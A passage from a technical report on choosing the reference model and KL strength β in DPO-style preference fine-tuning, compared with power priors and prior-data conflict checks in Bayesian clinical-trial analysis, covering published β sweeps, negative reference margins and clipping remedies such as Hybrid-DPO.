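| Tulu 2 7B | 8.50% | 10.46% (β = 0.02) | 7.85% (β = 1) | 11.17% (β = 1) |

A stronger reference helped when it came from the same family as the model in training. Llama 3 was by far the strongest model, with a win rate of 34.40%, but it was a worse reference for Mistral than Mistral's own starting point. Tulu 2 with the Mistral reference performed worse after training than before, and its output degenerated at every β of 0.1 or less. Four pairings can't establish what makes two models compatible, and Liu, Liu and Cohan say the field lacks a tool for measuring compatibility. Compatible models apparently don't need the same token vocabulary, since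 Llama 3 and Tulu 2 have different ones.

The DPO loss explains why the best β rose to 1 in the successful pairings. To fit a pair with 90% confidence, the model needs a log-probability margin equal to the reference margin plus 2.2/β. When the reference is another model, its margins differ from the start from those of the model being trained, and at β = 1 they make up a large part of the target. Much of the gain may therefore come from copying a better model. The model anchored to Mistral-7B-Instruct reached 20.25%, close to the 20.55% that Mistral-7B-Instruct scores by itself.

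Liu, Liu and Cohan also tried removing the reference from the DPO loss, which is equivalent to rewarding entropy and dropping the cross-entropy term. Mistral's best win rate fell from 16.25% to 12.84%, and its average answer grew from 359 to 745 tokens. Using the probability of the response without its prompt as the reference gave a best win rate of 13.63%. In this comparison, a reference conditioned on the prompt worked better than either alternative, although other reference-free methods add safeguards that the researchers deliberately left out.

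### Several references at once

A developer may want to stay near more than one model. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) gives the exact solution when each reference π_i has a weight w_i and the weights sum to 1. Training then maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · Σ w_i · KL(π, π_i)

Each KL term is the average of log π − log π_i, so the weighted sum is the average of log π − Σ w_i · log π_i. Apart from a constant, this is the KL divergence from a single distribution, the weighted geometric mean of the references. With two references, the optimum is

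π*(y|x) ∝ π_1(y|x)^w_1 · π_2(y|x)^w_2 · exp(r(x, y)/β)

In DPO, the weighted average of the references' log-probabilities replaces log π_ref. The geometric mean's normalising constant cancels between the two responses, as Z(x) does.

A developer who trusts the pretraining corpus more than a small set of demonstrations could use the geometric mean to discount supervised fine-tuning separately from pretraining, though this is again an inference. The fine-tuned model's probabilities are the pretrained model's times a factor for whatever the demonstrations changed. With weights of 0.3 on the pretrained model and 0.7 on the fine-tuned one, the geometric mean keeps the pretrained probabilities in full and raises the factor to the power 0.7, so the demonstrations count at 70%.

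With a geometric mean, a single reference can nearly rule out an answer. Suppose there are only two possible answers, and one reference gives the first a probability of 0.5 while another gives it 0.001. With equal weights, the geometric mean gives that answer about 3%. An earlier approximation to the same problem used a harmonic mean, which would give it 0.3%. A plain average would give it 25%. The combined reference is a plain average when the penalty uses the forward divergence, KL(π_i, π), which is averaged over the references' responses. A developer who combines a medical model with a legal one probably wants answers that either model could give, but the ordinary penalty favours answers that both could give.

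Statisticians with several old trials usually give each its own exponent:

prior(θ) ∝ L(θ; trial 1)^a1 × L(θ; trial 2)^a2 × p0(θ)

These exponents don't have to sum to 1. Two old trials of 100 patients, each with an exponent of 0.5, together contribute 100 patients, and a third trial would add more. In the fine-tuning formula, a new reference takes weight from the others while the total stays at β. To get separate exponents, the developer can choose a strength β_i for each reference, let β be their sum, and set w_i = β_i/β. The optimum becomes

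[π_1^β_1 · π_2^β_2 · exp(r)]^(1/β)

before rescaling. The brackets contain the power prior's form with one exponent per study, and the outer power is the sharpening that comes with any ordinary KL penalty.

It makes sense to keep the total fixed because two language models have usually trained on much of the same web text, which would count twice if each model had a full exponent. Two trials, by contrast, enrol different patients, so each brings new information. With weights that sum to 1, two identical references are equivalent to one.

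### What a given β means

The optimum depends on reward only through exp(r/β), so multiplying every reward by 10 has the same effect as dividing β by 10. In the earlier prompt, the reference gives response B a probability of 0.2, and B scores one point more than the alternative. At β = 1, B's optimal probability is 0.40. If a different reward model puts the lead at ten points, the same β gives B a probability above 0.999, as β = 0.1 did on the original scale. A β tuned for one reward model therefore doesn't carry over to another with a different spread of scores. DPO has no separate reward model to rescale, and the raters' choices set the unit of reward, so a lead of one point always corresponds to a 73% preference.

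Response length also affects how strongly a given β anchors the model. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so divergence adds up over the response. A model that diverges from its reference by 0.02 nats per token diverges by 2 nats over 100 tokens and 20 nats over 1,000. At β = 0.1, the penalty is 0.2 reward points for the shorter response and 2 for the longer one. The reward model usually gives one score per response regardless of length, so a fixed β constrains each token of a long response more tightly.

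Some methods use the average over tokens instead of the sum. Lambert gives the example of SimPO, a reference-free relative of DPO. If a penalty on divergence from a reference uses the average, β has to be multiplied by the response length to keep the strength it had with the sum. A β of 0.1 on the sum corresponds to 10 on the average for a 100-token answer and 100 for a 1,000-token answer, so no single β on the average matches it at both lengths.

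Developers also have to decide which tokens to include in the log-ratio. In *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024) trained models that solve problems by writing code and reading its results. They summed the log-ratios over everything the model wrote and left out the code interpreter's output, since the model had not generated it. The same β would have a different effect in a system that included those tokens.

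A penalty on a response's total difference from the reference can do little to limit large changes to single tokens. The penalty is the same whether 200 tokens each move by 0.05 nats or a single token moves by 10. When Liu, Liu and Cohan compared their tuned models with the reference token by token, most probabilities had changed little and a few had collapsed. Their example of an extreme shift is −10 nats, which makes a token about 22,000 times less likely. The token that marks the end of a response fell furthest on average, and it fell further at smaller β, which fits their finding that weaker anchors generally produced longer answers.

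For these reasons, it is better to report the divergence a run reached, in nats, than β alone. The divergence doesn't depend on the units of the reward, and it describes the finished model rather than a training setting. Lambert says researchers already watch it closely during training, partly because a very large value can be a sign of a bug. It also predicts some side effects. Lambert describes experiments by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal in which the divergence between the original and tuned models, measured only on prompts from the new task, closely tracked how much of its old tasks the model had forgotten (R² = 0.96). This held across several kinds of training, including both supervised and reinforcement learning.

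Shenfeld and colleagues measured KL divergence by averaging over the original model's responses, whereas the training penalty averages over the new model's. These two directions can give very different values. A useful report of KL divergence would therefore specify the reference, the prompts, the direction and whether the figure is per response or per token. Even then, equal divergence doesn't mean equal quality. Lambert notes that reinforcement learning typically produces a much larger KL divergence than best-of-N sampling, which generates several answers and keeps the highest-scoring one.

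### Published values

The usual range for the strength, 0.01 to 0.1, is based on papers from 2022 to 2024 that Slocum and colleagues cite. Each value is easier to interpret alongside the reference and data used with it.

| Work | Reference | β | Preference data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr and Tulu 2 | Supervised fine-tuned model | 0.1 | UltraFeedback |
| Liu, Liu and Cohan | Supervised fine-tuned model | 0.01 for Mistral, 0.02 for Tulu 2 (best of five) | UltraFeedback |
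| Liu, Liu and Cohan | Stronger model from the same family | 1 (best of five) | UltraFeedback |
| Slocum and colleagues | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.1 | Human choices between chat responses |
| Xiong and colleagues | Model from the previous training round | 0.1 (best of three) | Correct and incorrect solutions to maths problems |

The best anchoring strength for one reference was up to a hundred times the best for another, with the same starting model, data and test. Accounts of which strengths people used are also unreliable. Liu, Liu and Cohan give Zephyr's setting as 0.1, while Xiong and colleagues cite the Zephyr work as evidence that 0.01 performs better.

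A β of 0.01 loosens the anchor less drastically than it seems to. Fitting a pair with 90% confidence would take a relative shift of 220 nats, but if each response has 200 tokens, that comes to about half a nat per token across the two responses.

The safe range below the best β is narrow, and one model's best value can make another model worse. In the sweep with each model's own starting point as reference, Mistral's win rate rose from 14.03% at β = 0.1 to 16.25% at 0.01, then fell to 12.36% at 0.005. Tulu 2 peaked at 10.46% at 0.02. At 0.01, Mistral's best value, it dropped to 7.86%, below its score before DPO, and at 0.005 it produced degenerate text.

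The share of held-out preference pairs in which Mistral gave the preferred response the higher probability rose from 43.5% before training to 60.5% at β = 0.01 and 70.4% at β = 0.005. That share kept rising even after the quality of the model's generated answers had dropped, so β has to be chosen by judging those answers.

Xiong and colleagues also found that a middle value of β worked best, but for a different reason. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model in three rounds, each using solutions from the latest models, and tested β at 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5. Accuracy was 81.7%, 83.9% and 82.8% respectively on GSM8K, and 50.1%, 51.2% and 49.7% on MATH. The smallest β gave the largest gain in the first round, but the weakly anchored model's solutions soon became less varied, which they think made them poorer training data for the later rounds.

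All these sweeps used models of about 7 billion parameters, and Liu, Liu and Cohan leave open whether their findings apply to larger ones. The published numbers are a reasonable starting point for a search, but they don't replace it.

### A formula for the trial exponent

For the power prior, Reznik replaces the search with the formula from the previous section, a0 = d/(2·N·D + d), where d is the number of parameters, N is the number of old patients and D is the divergence per patient in nats. The derivation shows when the formula is reliable.

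Reznik scores a prior by how well it predicts the new patients' outcomes. The score is the extra log-loss, in nats, compared with a prediction from the true rate. Raising a0 affects this loss in two ways.

One effect of raising the exponent a0 is to make the prior more precise. The prior is roughly a normal distribution, as narrow as one from a trial of a0·N patients. When it is used to predict outcomes for n new patients, the remaining uncertainty adds about (d/2) · log(n/(a0·N)) to the total log loss, and this amount falls as a0 rises.

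But a precise prior in the wrong place does more damage. The damage depends on how far the log of the prior drops between its peak and today's true rate, and this drop is a0 times the corresponding drop in the old log-likelihood. On average, the old log-likelihood drops by N·D because the two populations differ. It drops by another d/2 because its peak is at the old trial's estimate, which always fits the old patients a little better than their own true rate does. (Wilks' theorem supplies the d/2.)

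Adding the two effects and leaving out anything that doesn't involve a0 gives

−(d/2) · log a0 + a0 · (N·D + d/2)

The minimum is where d/(2·a0) = N·D + d/2, and rearranging gives Reznik's exponent. Multiplying the exponent by N gives the effective sample size m, which satisfies

1/m = 1/N + 2D/d

If the populations are identical, D is zero and the old trial counts in full. If they differ at all, m cannot exceed d/(2D), no matter how many patients the old trial had.

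In the running example, with true rates of 0.3 and 0.5, the cap is 6.1 patients, so the old trial was worth about six patients whether it had enrolled 100 or 10,000. With 100 old patients, the best exponent is about 0.06, which gives a posterior mean of 0.48.

Those true rates are assumed, and the result is sensitive to them. Twenty responders among the 40 new patients are also compatible with a true rate of 0.4, which would make D 0.022, the old trial worth 19 patients, and the exponent 0.19. Reznik treats D as an input, which analysts can estimate from the spread among several old trials or take from the scenarios they already plan for. Other methods learn the exponent from the new data.

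### The cost of a wrong exponent

For a yes-or-no outcome, the loss can be computed exactly, so Reznik checks the formula against it. The new trial in every row has 4,096 patients, and losses are in nats over the whole trial.

| Old rate | New rate | Old patients | a0 from the formula | Exact best a0 | Loss at the best a0 | Loss at a0 = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.50 | 50 | 0.108 | 0.097 | 3.26 | 6.28 |
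| 0.30 | 0.50 | 200 | 0.0295 | 0.0264 | 3.22 | 17.2 |
| 0.30 | 0.50 | 1,000 | 0.0060 | 0.0054 | 3.21 | 67.4 |
| 0.40 | 0.50 | 1,000 | 0.0242 | 0.0239 | 2.56 | 17.0 |
| 0.45 | 0.50 | 1,000 | 0.0908 | 0.0895 | 1.91 | 4.84 |
| 0.20 | 0.35 | 500 | 0.0181 | 0.0170 | 3.02 | 25.5 |

The formula comes within about 11% of the exact exponent in every row. The last column matters more because, with true rates of 0.3 and 0.5, increasing the number of old patients from 50 to 1,000 barely changes the loss at the best exponent but multiplies the loss from full borrowing by more than ten.

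Ignoring the old trial gives a loss of about 3.9 nats for any row of the table, according to the standard large-sample approximation, which Reznik cites. When the rates are 0.3 and 0.5, perfect discounting reduces this loss by only 0.7 nats, while full borrowing from 1,000 patients increases it by more than 60. When the rates are 0.45 and 0.5, perfect discounting reduces it by about 2 nats and full borrowing increases it by only 1. Borrowing can reduce the loss only modestly in all these cases, and the amount it can add grows with the size of the old trial.

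The loss is fairly flat near its minimum. Using c times the best exponent adds (d/2) · (c − 1 − log c) nats. For one parameter, doubling the best exponent adds only 0.15 nats, and Reznik concludes that an estimate of D correct to an order of magnitude is good enough. But too large an exponent is worse than too small a one. An exponent ten times too small adds 0.7 nats, while one ten times too large adds 3.3, which doubles the loss in the third row. An analyst who is unsure how different the populations are should therefore choose a high estimate of D and borrow less.

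Discounting the full old trial to the weight of six patients is better than picking six of its patients at random and counting them fully. Discounting keeps the full trial's estimate of 30%. A random six are a noisy sample, and four of them might be responders, or none. Reznik puts the advantage of discounting over the best possible subset at up to d/2 nats, or half a nat for a single response rate.

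Starting with a large exponent and lowering it as new patients arrive doesn't help either, because the old trial's influence already fades. If the old trial counts as six patients, it has half the weight after six new patients and a tenth after 54. Reznik proves that, to a close approximation, the same exponent is best at every stage. For the 0.3 and 0.5 example with 1,000 old patients, the best effective size, calculated exactly, was 6.00 whether 8 or 512 new patients had arrived.

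All of this concerns prediction. A regulator who cares about false positives, or an analyst who wants to minimize error in the estimated rate, might need a different exponent. Reznik expects a similar trade-off for estimation error, with a different constant, but has not worked it out.

### A question with five fixed answers

As argued in the previous section, a language model has no effective sample size until someone defines an experiment to measure it. A multiple-choice question provides such an experiment. The following illustration, which is original to this report, applies Reznik's formula to a reference model.

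Suppose a developer wants a model to give five possible answers to a survey question in the same proportions as some population would. Five proportions that sum to 1 have four free parameters, so d = 4. The reference's probabilities play the part of the old trial, and each label from a member of the population is a new patient. The developer can sample the reference as often as they like, so N is effectively unlimited and only the cap matters:

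m = d/(2D) = 4/(2D)

Suppose the reference gives five answers probabilities of 40%, 28%, 15%, 12% and 5%, while the population is evenly divided among them. The divergence between the two is 0.2 nats, so the reference is worth 4/(2 × 0.2) = 10 labels. With 30 new labels, the reference should get a quarter of the total weight. If 5 of the 30 people chose the first answer, the combined count is 5 + 10 × 0.40 = 9 out of 40, and the estimate is 22.5%. The labels alone would give 17%.

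The developer should add the reference's exact probabilities, as here, because sampling ten answers would repeat the mistake of keeping six old patients. If the divergence were 0.05 nats, the reference would be worth 40 labels, and at 0.8 nats it would be worth two or three. The size of the pretraining corpus affects the calculation only through how closely the reference matches the population.

To use this, the developer would have to estimate D, perhaps from similar questions that already have hundreds of labels. Thirty labels are too few, because chance alone would produce an apparent divergence of about 0.07 nats even if the reference matched the population perfectly. The result also doesn't translate into a value of β, because the formula averages proportions, weighted a quarter to three quarters, while a KL penalty averages log-probabilities and sharpens the resulting distribution.

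The calculation fails for free text in several places, most obviously in the definition of d. If every possible response is a separate category, d is enormous and so is the cap. If d is the number of parameters in the network, a model with 7 billion parameters that is 20 nats from its target would be worth 175 million labels. Neither number is meaningful, because the derivation assumes that the data determine each parameter precisely, and preference data come nowhere near doing that for a neural network.

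The labels also differ, because each label in the survey question is a draw from the distribution that the model should match, while a preference pair only records which of two responses somebody liked better. The developer may not want to match a population at all. The divergence D cannot be computed either, since that would require the probabilities of whole responses under an ideal model that nobody has. Liu, Liu and Cohan point out that the divergence is hard to estimate even between two existing models, because the space of possible responses is so large that the estimates vary widely.

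For free text, theory connects β only loosely with the amount of preference data. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* bounds how far a policy trained on an estimated reward falls short of the best policy for the same β. If the other terms stay fixed, the bound is proportional to 1/(β·n), where n is the number of preference pairs, so doubling β tightens it as much as doubling the data. The tighter bound doesn't justify a large β, because a stronger anchor also keeps the best policy closer to the reference and limits the reward it can gain. The bound's constants are also too large for it to be used to set β. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, it includes a factor of about 7,000, before the terms for coverage and the complexity of the reward model.

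## Checking whether the reference and the preference data conflict

Reznik's formula requires the gap between the old and new populations, which an analyst rarely knows when a trial begins. Once results from new patients arrive, the analyst can check for prior-data conflict, meaning new data that would be surprising if the prior were right. Developers can run a similar check on preference pairs before training, using only the reference model's probabilities. This check takes little compute, but a bad result can have several causes, and most published remedies are based on the assumption that the reference is at fault.

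### Surprise under the prior

The standard check goes back to *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness* (Box, 1980), which separates estimating the unknowns in a model from criticising the model. For criticism, Box used the prior predictive distribution, which gives the probability of each possible dataset before the trial, averaged over the prior. A dataset far out in the tail of this distribution casts doubt on the assumptions. The posterior does not show this conflict. In the running example, full borrowing produces a narrower posterior than either trial would give alone, even though the two trials disagree.

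Box's check tests the prior together with the assumptions about how the data arise. Evans and Moshonov (2006, *Checking for Prior-Data Conflict*) isolate the prior by checking only a minimal sufficient statistic, the shortest summary of the data that keeps all their information about θ. For a response rate, this is the number of responders. If the first 20 new patients all responded and the last 20 did not, that order would be evidence against the assumption that every patient has the same chance of responding. It would not be evidence against the prior, because once the number of responders is fixed, the probability of any particular order doesn't depend on θ.

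Their p-value is the total probability, under the prior, of every outcome no more likely than the observed one. One of their examples has a Beta(5, 20) prior, centred on 20%, and ten new observations. Nine successes give p = 0.0001, a clear conflict, while one success gives p = 0.74.

In the running example, the full-weight prior is Beta(31, 71), which implies about 12 responders among 40 new patients, with a standard deviation of 3.4. The 20 observed responders are 2.3 standard deviations above that (p = 0.03). At a0 = 0.1, the prior is Beta(4, 8), which implies about 13 responders with a standard deviation of 6.0, so 20 is only 1.1 standard deviations above the expected number (p = 0.25).

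Both calculations use the same two trials and differ only in the weight, so the check tests the old data at a particular weight. A weak enough prior passes whatever the new results are. At a0 = 0.1, the prior has a mean of 0.33 and a standard deviation of 0.13, so a true rate of 0.5 would not conflict with it, however many new patients were enrolled.

A conflict can also be real but harmless, because new data eventually outweigh any fixed prior. Evans and Moshonov suggest comparing the estimate with the one from a flat prior and ignoring the conflict if the difference is too small to matter. If half of n new patients respond, the most probable response rate under full borrowing differs from the flat-prior one by 20/(100 + n), which is 14 percentage points for 40 patients and 5 for 300.

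Statisticians disagree about what to do when the difference matters. Evans and Moshonov prefer collecting more data, and think adjusting a prior just to avoid a conflict is hard to justify. *Elicitation, measuring bias, checking for prior-data conflict and inference* (2017) recommends replacing the prior with a less concentrated one, which is close to lowering a0. But *On one-sample Bayesian tests for the mean* (2019) warns that spreading the prior out until the conflict disappears biases the analysis. An analyst who fixes the sequence of weaker priors before seeing the data at least avoids choosing one for its result. Some trial methods compute the exponent from the conflict p-value.

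### Changing the weights slightly

Another test changes the weight of the prior and the likelihood, one at a time, and measures how much the posterior changes. In *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling*, Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues (2021) raise first the prior and then the likelihood to an exponent near 1. They reweight the samples already drawn from the posterior instead of refitting the model each time. Each sample's weight is its prior density, or its likelihood, raised to the power of the exponent minus 1.

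If the posterior responds only to the likelihood, the data dominate and the prior is harmless. If it responds to both the prior and the likelihood, the two probably conflict. If it responds to the prior but hardly to the likelihood, the data are too weak to settle the question. Kallioinen and colleagues give the example of an event thought to happen once in 1,000 that never occurs in 100 observations.

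With a flat initial prior, raising a power prior to an exponent multiplies a0 by that exponent, so the running example needs no new method. Under full borrowing, the posterior mean is 0.36. Doubling the old trial's weight lowers it to 0.33, a shift of 0.6 posterior standard deviations, and doubling the new trial's weight raises it to 0.39, a shift of 0.8. Shifts in opposite directions indicate a conflict. Kallioinen and colleagues' threshold for concern corresponds to a shift of roughly 0.3 standard deviations for a doubling, and even at a0 = 0.1, doubling the old trial's weight still shifts the mean by 0.4.

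A case study by Kallioinen and colleagues shows how a prior can conflict with data by accident. They predicted body fat from 13 measurements and gave every coefficient the same normal prior with a standard deviation of 1. The check flagged only wrist circumference. Wrists vary far less than abdomens (a variance of 0.83 against 102.65), so the wrist coefficient has to be larger, and the prior restricted it despite being vague for the other measurements. Rescaling the priors moved the coefficient from −1.45 to −1.86. They changed the prior because it was a careless default, but they say that a prior based on real knowledge may be worth keeping, and they advise against repeatedly adjusting priors until the warnings stop.

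### The reference margin as a check

For a preference pair, the natural quantity to examine is the reference margin, which is negative when the reference favours the rejected response. If the preferred response leads by Δr reward points, the formula for the best policy gives

margin of the best policy = reference margin + Δr/β

Slightly changing the exponent on the reference scales the first term in proportion, and slightly changing the exponent on exp(r/β) scales the second, so the two terms are the sensitivities that power-scaling measures. They have opposite signs when the reference margin is negative, as in the trial.

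Negative margins are common. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, computed margins on the UltraFeedback training pairs for three references built on Llama 3 8B: the pretrained model, a supervised fine-tuned version, and a version further trained with SimPO, the reference-free method. The stronger references had fewer negative margins, but about 45% of pairs were negative even for the SimPO model. Liu, Liu and Cohan's Mistral model did worse before DPO, ranking only 43.5% of held-out pairs correctly. Angelica Chen and colleagues raised the concern as early as 2024 in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*.

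If a model's probabilities had nothing to do with raters' choices, it would have negative margins on half the pairs. A share of 45% therefore shows that the reference contains little information about which response raters prefer, not that it systematically favors the responses they reject.

How much this lack of information matters depends on β, and a version of Box's check can measure it. I infer this version from the power-prior form π_ref^β · exp(r), where exp(r) is on the scale of the raters' odds. At strength β, the reference counts as much as a group of raters who pick the preferred response with probability σ(β × margin). Averaging σ(β × |margin|) over all pairs gives the agreement between reference and raters that β implies, which a developer can compare with the observed agreement.

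*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports reference margins for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs derived from UltraFeedback. The margins had a standard deviation of 46.69 nats, and close to 45% were negative. If they follow a normal curve centred near zero, a rough calculation implies that the reference and the raters should agree on about 89% of pairs at β = 0.1 and 59% at β = 0.01. They agreed on about 55%. The conflict is therefore severe at β = 0.1 and mild at β = 0.01, just as the conflict in the trial depended on the weight given to the old evidence.

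### When the best policy still favours the rejected response

A strong enough anchor can leave the best policy on the reference's side of a pair even when the reward is correct. The formula above gives the threshold directly. If the reference margin is −m, the best policy's margin is Δr/β − m, which is negative whenever

β > Δr/m

Yang and colleagues derive this condition, which gives the crossover at β = 0.455 in the earlier two-response prompt. The reversal happens when the reference's bias toward the rejected response, weighted by β, is stronger than the raters' preference for the other response.

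They report that 45.5% of their pairs were past the threshold at β = 0.1. That figure depends heavily on the scale of the reward. Δr/β averaged 0.20, so the preferred response led by an average of 0.02 points of reward. Under Bradley–Terry, raters would then pick it 50.5% of the time, barely more often than chance. The scores seem more likely to come from a reward model with a narrower scale. If the preferred response led by one point on every pair and the spread of margins stayed the same, about 37% of pairs would be past the threshold at β = 0.1, and about 1% at β = 0.01.

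A reversed pair is an error only if the reference has more weight than it deserves. Similarly, a trial analyst who trusts data from 100 earlier patients with a lower response rate will report a rate below 50% even though half the new patients responded. That estimate is reasonable if the earlier data deserve the weight they were given.

### What DPO does with these pairs

Yang and colleagues prove that, for a pair past the threshold, a policy can improve on the reference and lower the DPO loss while still favouring the rejected response. This happens whenever the policy's margin lies between the reference margin and zero. If the reference margin is −3, for example, a policy with a margin of −1 has a lower DPO loss than the reference but is still more likely to produce the rejected response than the preferred one.

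They also state a stronger theorem: DPO and reward-based fine-tuning have the same objective only if no pair in the data is past the threshold. Their argument doesn't establish this. It shows that raising the margin above that of the best policy lowers the DPO loss on the pair. But when a pair has a single label, the loss falls with every increase in the margin, on either side of the threshold. Suppose instead that a share p of many raters prefers the first response. The expected loss is then

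−p · log σ(z) − (1 − p) · log σ(−z), with z = β × (policy margin − reference margin)

The expected DPO loss on a pair is lowest when σ(z) = p. Under Bradley–Terry this means z = Δr, so the policy margin is the reference margin plus Δr/β, as in reward-based fine-tuning. If the model is flexible enough, DPO and reward-based fine-tuning lead to the same policy, whether or not the reference ranks the pair in the opposite order from the preference data. A separate problem is that when each pair has only one label, DPO has no finite optimum on any pair.

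The practical concern is how fast the model learns. Each pair affects the DPO update in proportion to a weight,

w = σ(−β × (policy margin − reference margin))

which starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the policy moves away from the reference. Yuan and colleagues give an example with β = 1, a reference margin of −3 and a policy margin of −1. The weight has already dropped to 0.119, although the model still ranks the pair wrongly. They call this premature satisfaction.

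How much the weight shrinks depends on β times the margin. The table gives the weight when the policy reaches equal probability for both responses.

| Reference margin | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 nats | 0.05 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| −50 nats | Practically zero | 0.007 | 0.38 |

The weight barely changes when either the margin or β is small. At β = 0.1, it is close to zero for a margin of −50, and margins of that size are common for whole responses.

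### Adding a constraint

Yang and colleagues propose constrained preference optimisation, which adds γ times the average policy margin to the training objective. This rewards the model directly for ranking pairs as the raters did. After an approximation, the loss for a pair becomes

−log σ( β × (policy margin − reference margin) − γ × [1/π_ref(y_w|x) + 1/π_ref(y_l|x)] )

The subtracted term raises the target, so the update stays strong for longer. With a large enough γ, the best policy provably favours the preferred response on every pair in the dataset. But the formula as written is unusable for long text. A 200-token response that averages one nat per token has a probability of e^(−200), and the reciprocal is about 10^87. A working version has to rescale these probabilities.

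On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the new method won 32.6% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, against 28.9% for DPO and 30.0% for SimPO. Its length-corrected score on AlpacaEval 2 was 26.6%, against 25.1% for DPO and 25.9% for SimPO. The gains are small, and the Arena-Hard intervals for the new method and SimPO overlap.

A second experiment is more informative because Yang and colleagues damaged the reference on purpose. They fine-tuned the model on rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data, then ran preference training on the remaining pairs with correct labels. A newer judge model scored the results on AlpacaEval 2.

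| Data used to damage the reference | Negative margins | DPO | Constrained method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 53.2% | 17.2% | 27.6% |
| 30% | 56.9% | 15.5% | 27.4% |
| 40% | 60.1% | 16.0% | 24.3% |

A gap of 8 to 12 points is hard to dismiss. Training also started from the damaged model, so the experiment can't separate the harm of a bad anchor from the harm of a bad starting point. It does show that plain DPO recovers poorly when the same damaged model is used for both.

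### Clipping negative margins

Yuan and colleagues make a simpler change. Their method, Hybrid-DPO, replaces any negative reference margin with zero:

−log σ( β × (policy margin − max(0, reference margin)) )

Pairs with a positive margin train exactly as in DPO. For the other pairs, the loss omits the reference, and each pair's weight stays above one half until the model ranks that pair correctly.

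Yang and colleagues also derive a second version of their method, with a smoothed minimum margin for each pair. Rearranging its loss gives exactly the smoothed form of Hybrid-DPO. The two groups thus reach the same remedy, one from a constraint on the best policy and the other from the shape of the gradient. Yang and colleagues leave testing that version experimentally to future work, so the evidence for it comes mainly from Yuan and colleagues.

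Their cleanest comparison trains the same supervised fine-tuned Llama 3 8B model on UltraFeedback. Another baseline adds a term to DPO that rewards assigning a high probability to the preferred response.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Held-out pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 24.3% | 21.9% | 55.9% |
| DPO with the added term | 26.1% | 21.9% | 56.3% |
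| Clipped margins | 28.8% | 28.5% | 60.4% |

The paper's headline figure is larger, an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO across four starting models. Those runs also used a SimPO-trained model as the reference and required an extra margin of 10 nats on every pair. For the two Llama models, the full method beat DPO by an average of 8.9 points on AlpacaEval 2. Clipping alone beat DPO by 4.7 points, about half of that gain.

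Premature satisfaction probably isn't the main reason clipping helped. The direct comparison of ranking accuracy used β = 0.01, a hundredth of the value in the 0.119 example. At that strength, a pair with a reference margin of −50 starts with a weight of 0.50 under DPO and still has 0.38 when the model gives both responses equal probability. With clipping, the weight starts at 0.62 and falls to 0.50. Clipping therefore gives difficult pairs moderately more influence throughout training, but their gradient had not vanished without it. The DPO model was also far from the best policy for β = 0.01, which would rank almost every pair correctly if margins were spread as in Yang and colleagues' data and each preferred response led by one point of reward. After one pass through the data, the model ranked 55.9% of pairs correctly.

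The gains may come with worse performance on other tasks. On the GSM8K maths test, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 74.8% before preference training, 73.5% after DPO and 70.3% after Hybrid-DPO. Averaged over GSM8K and five other tests, Hybrid-DPO scored higher than DPO for three of the four starting models, but lower for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

Yang and colleagues' results for clipping are less encouraging. Their clipped-reference baseline on Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 23.9% on AlpacaEval 2, against 34.0% for their constrained method. That comparison didn't include plain DPO, so it doesn't show whether clipping helped. Yuan and colleagues' DPO result can't be used instead, because the two papers report very different DPO scores for the same starting model and benchmark: 40.9% in Yuan and colleagues' paper and 25.1% in Yang and colleagues'. That difference is larger than the gain over DPO that either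 paper reports for this model.

### An all-or-nothing discount

In power prior terms, clipping gives the reference an exponent of 1 on pairs where it agrees with the label and 0 where it doesn't. A trial statistician wouldn't discount data this way, because it would mean keeping the patients from earlier trials whose outcomes support the new result and discarding the rest, making the two sources seem to agree much better than they do.

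The effect of clipping also depends on which response the label favours. Suppose the reference gives A a margin of 3 nats over B, and raters divide evenly. When the label favours A, the reference margin is +3 and stays in the loss. When it favours B, the margin is −3 and clipping sets it to 0. DPO's optimum without clipping would keep the full margin of 3 for A. With clipping, setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives a margin of 1.5 at any β, which is half the reference margin.

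This is reasonable if the reference deserves about half its weight. But clipping would treat an excellent reference and a useless one the same way. It also sets every negative margin to zero, whether the margin is −0.1 nats, which is close to a tie, or −100. A smoother rule would reduce the weight gradually, and Yuan and colleagues suggest adaptive thresholds for further work.

### Three causes of a negative margin

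Clipping is the right response to a negative margin only if the label is correct and the reference is wrong. No published study seems to have separated the causes of negative margins, so the tests below are inferred from how margins and labels work.

A response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so longer responses are less probable. Suppose the preferred response has 300 tokens, the rejected one has 200, and both average −0.8 nats per token under the reference. The margin, preferred minus rejected, is −240 − (−160) = −80 nats, even though the per-token averages are equal. At that rate, a difference of 58 tokens produces a margin as large as the standard deviation that Yang and colleagues measured. Their study and the one by Yuan and colleagues both used margins for whole responses, so length may explain a good part of the negative margins they found.

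Dividing each log-probability by the response's length removes most of this effect. It may overcorrect, because the later tokens of a long answer are often easier to predict, which raises the longer response's average. Comparing only pairs whose lengths differ by less than 10% avoids this problem but leaves a smaller sample. If the share of negative margins falls sharply under both tests, the conflict is mostly due to length.

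A margin that comes from length still affects training, because DPO uses summed token log-probabilities, but it calls for a different remedy. A developer who wants longer answers may be content to weaken the anchor, while one who doesn't should check whether raters are rewarding length for its own sake.

A single preference label is weak evidence, since 27% of raters still choose the other response when one leads by one point of reward. In some pairs with a negative margin, then, the reference is right and the label is wrong. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that clipping may amplify the noise in these cases, because it removes the only restraint on learning the wrong label.

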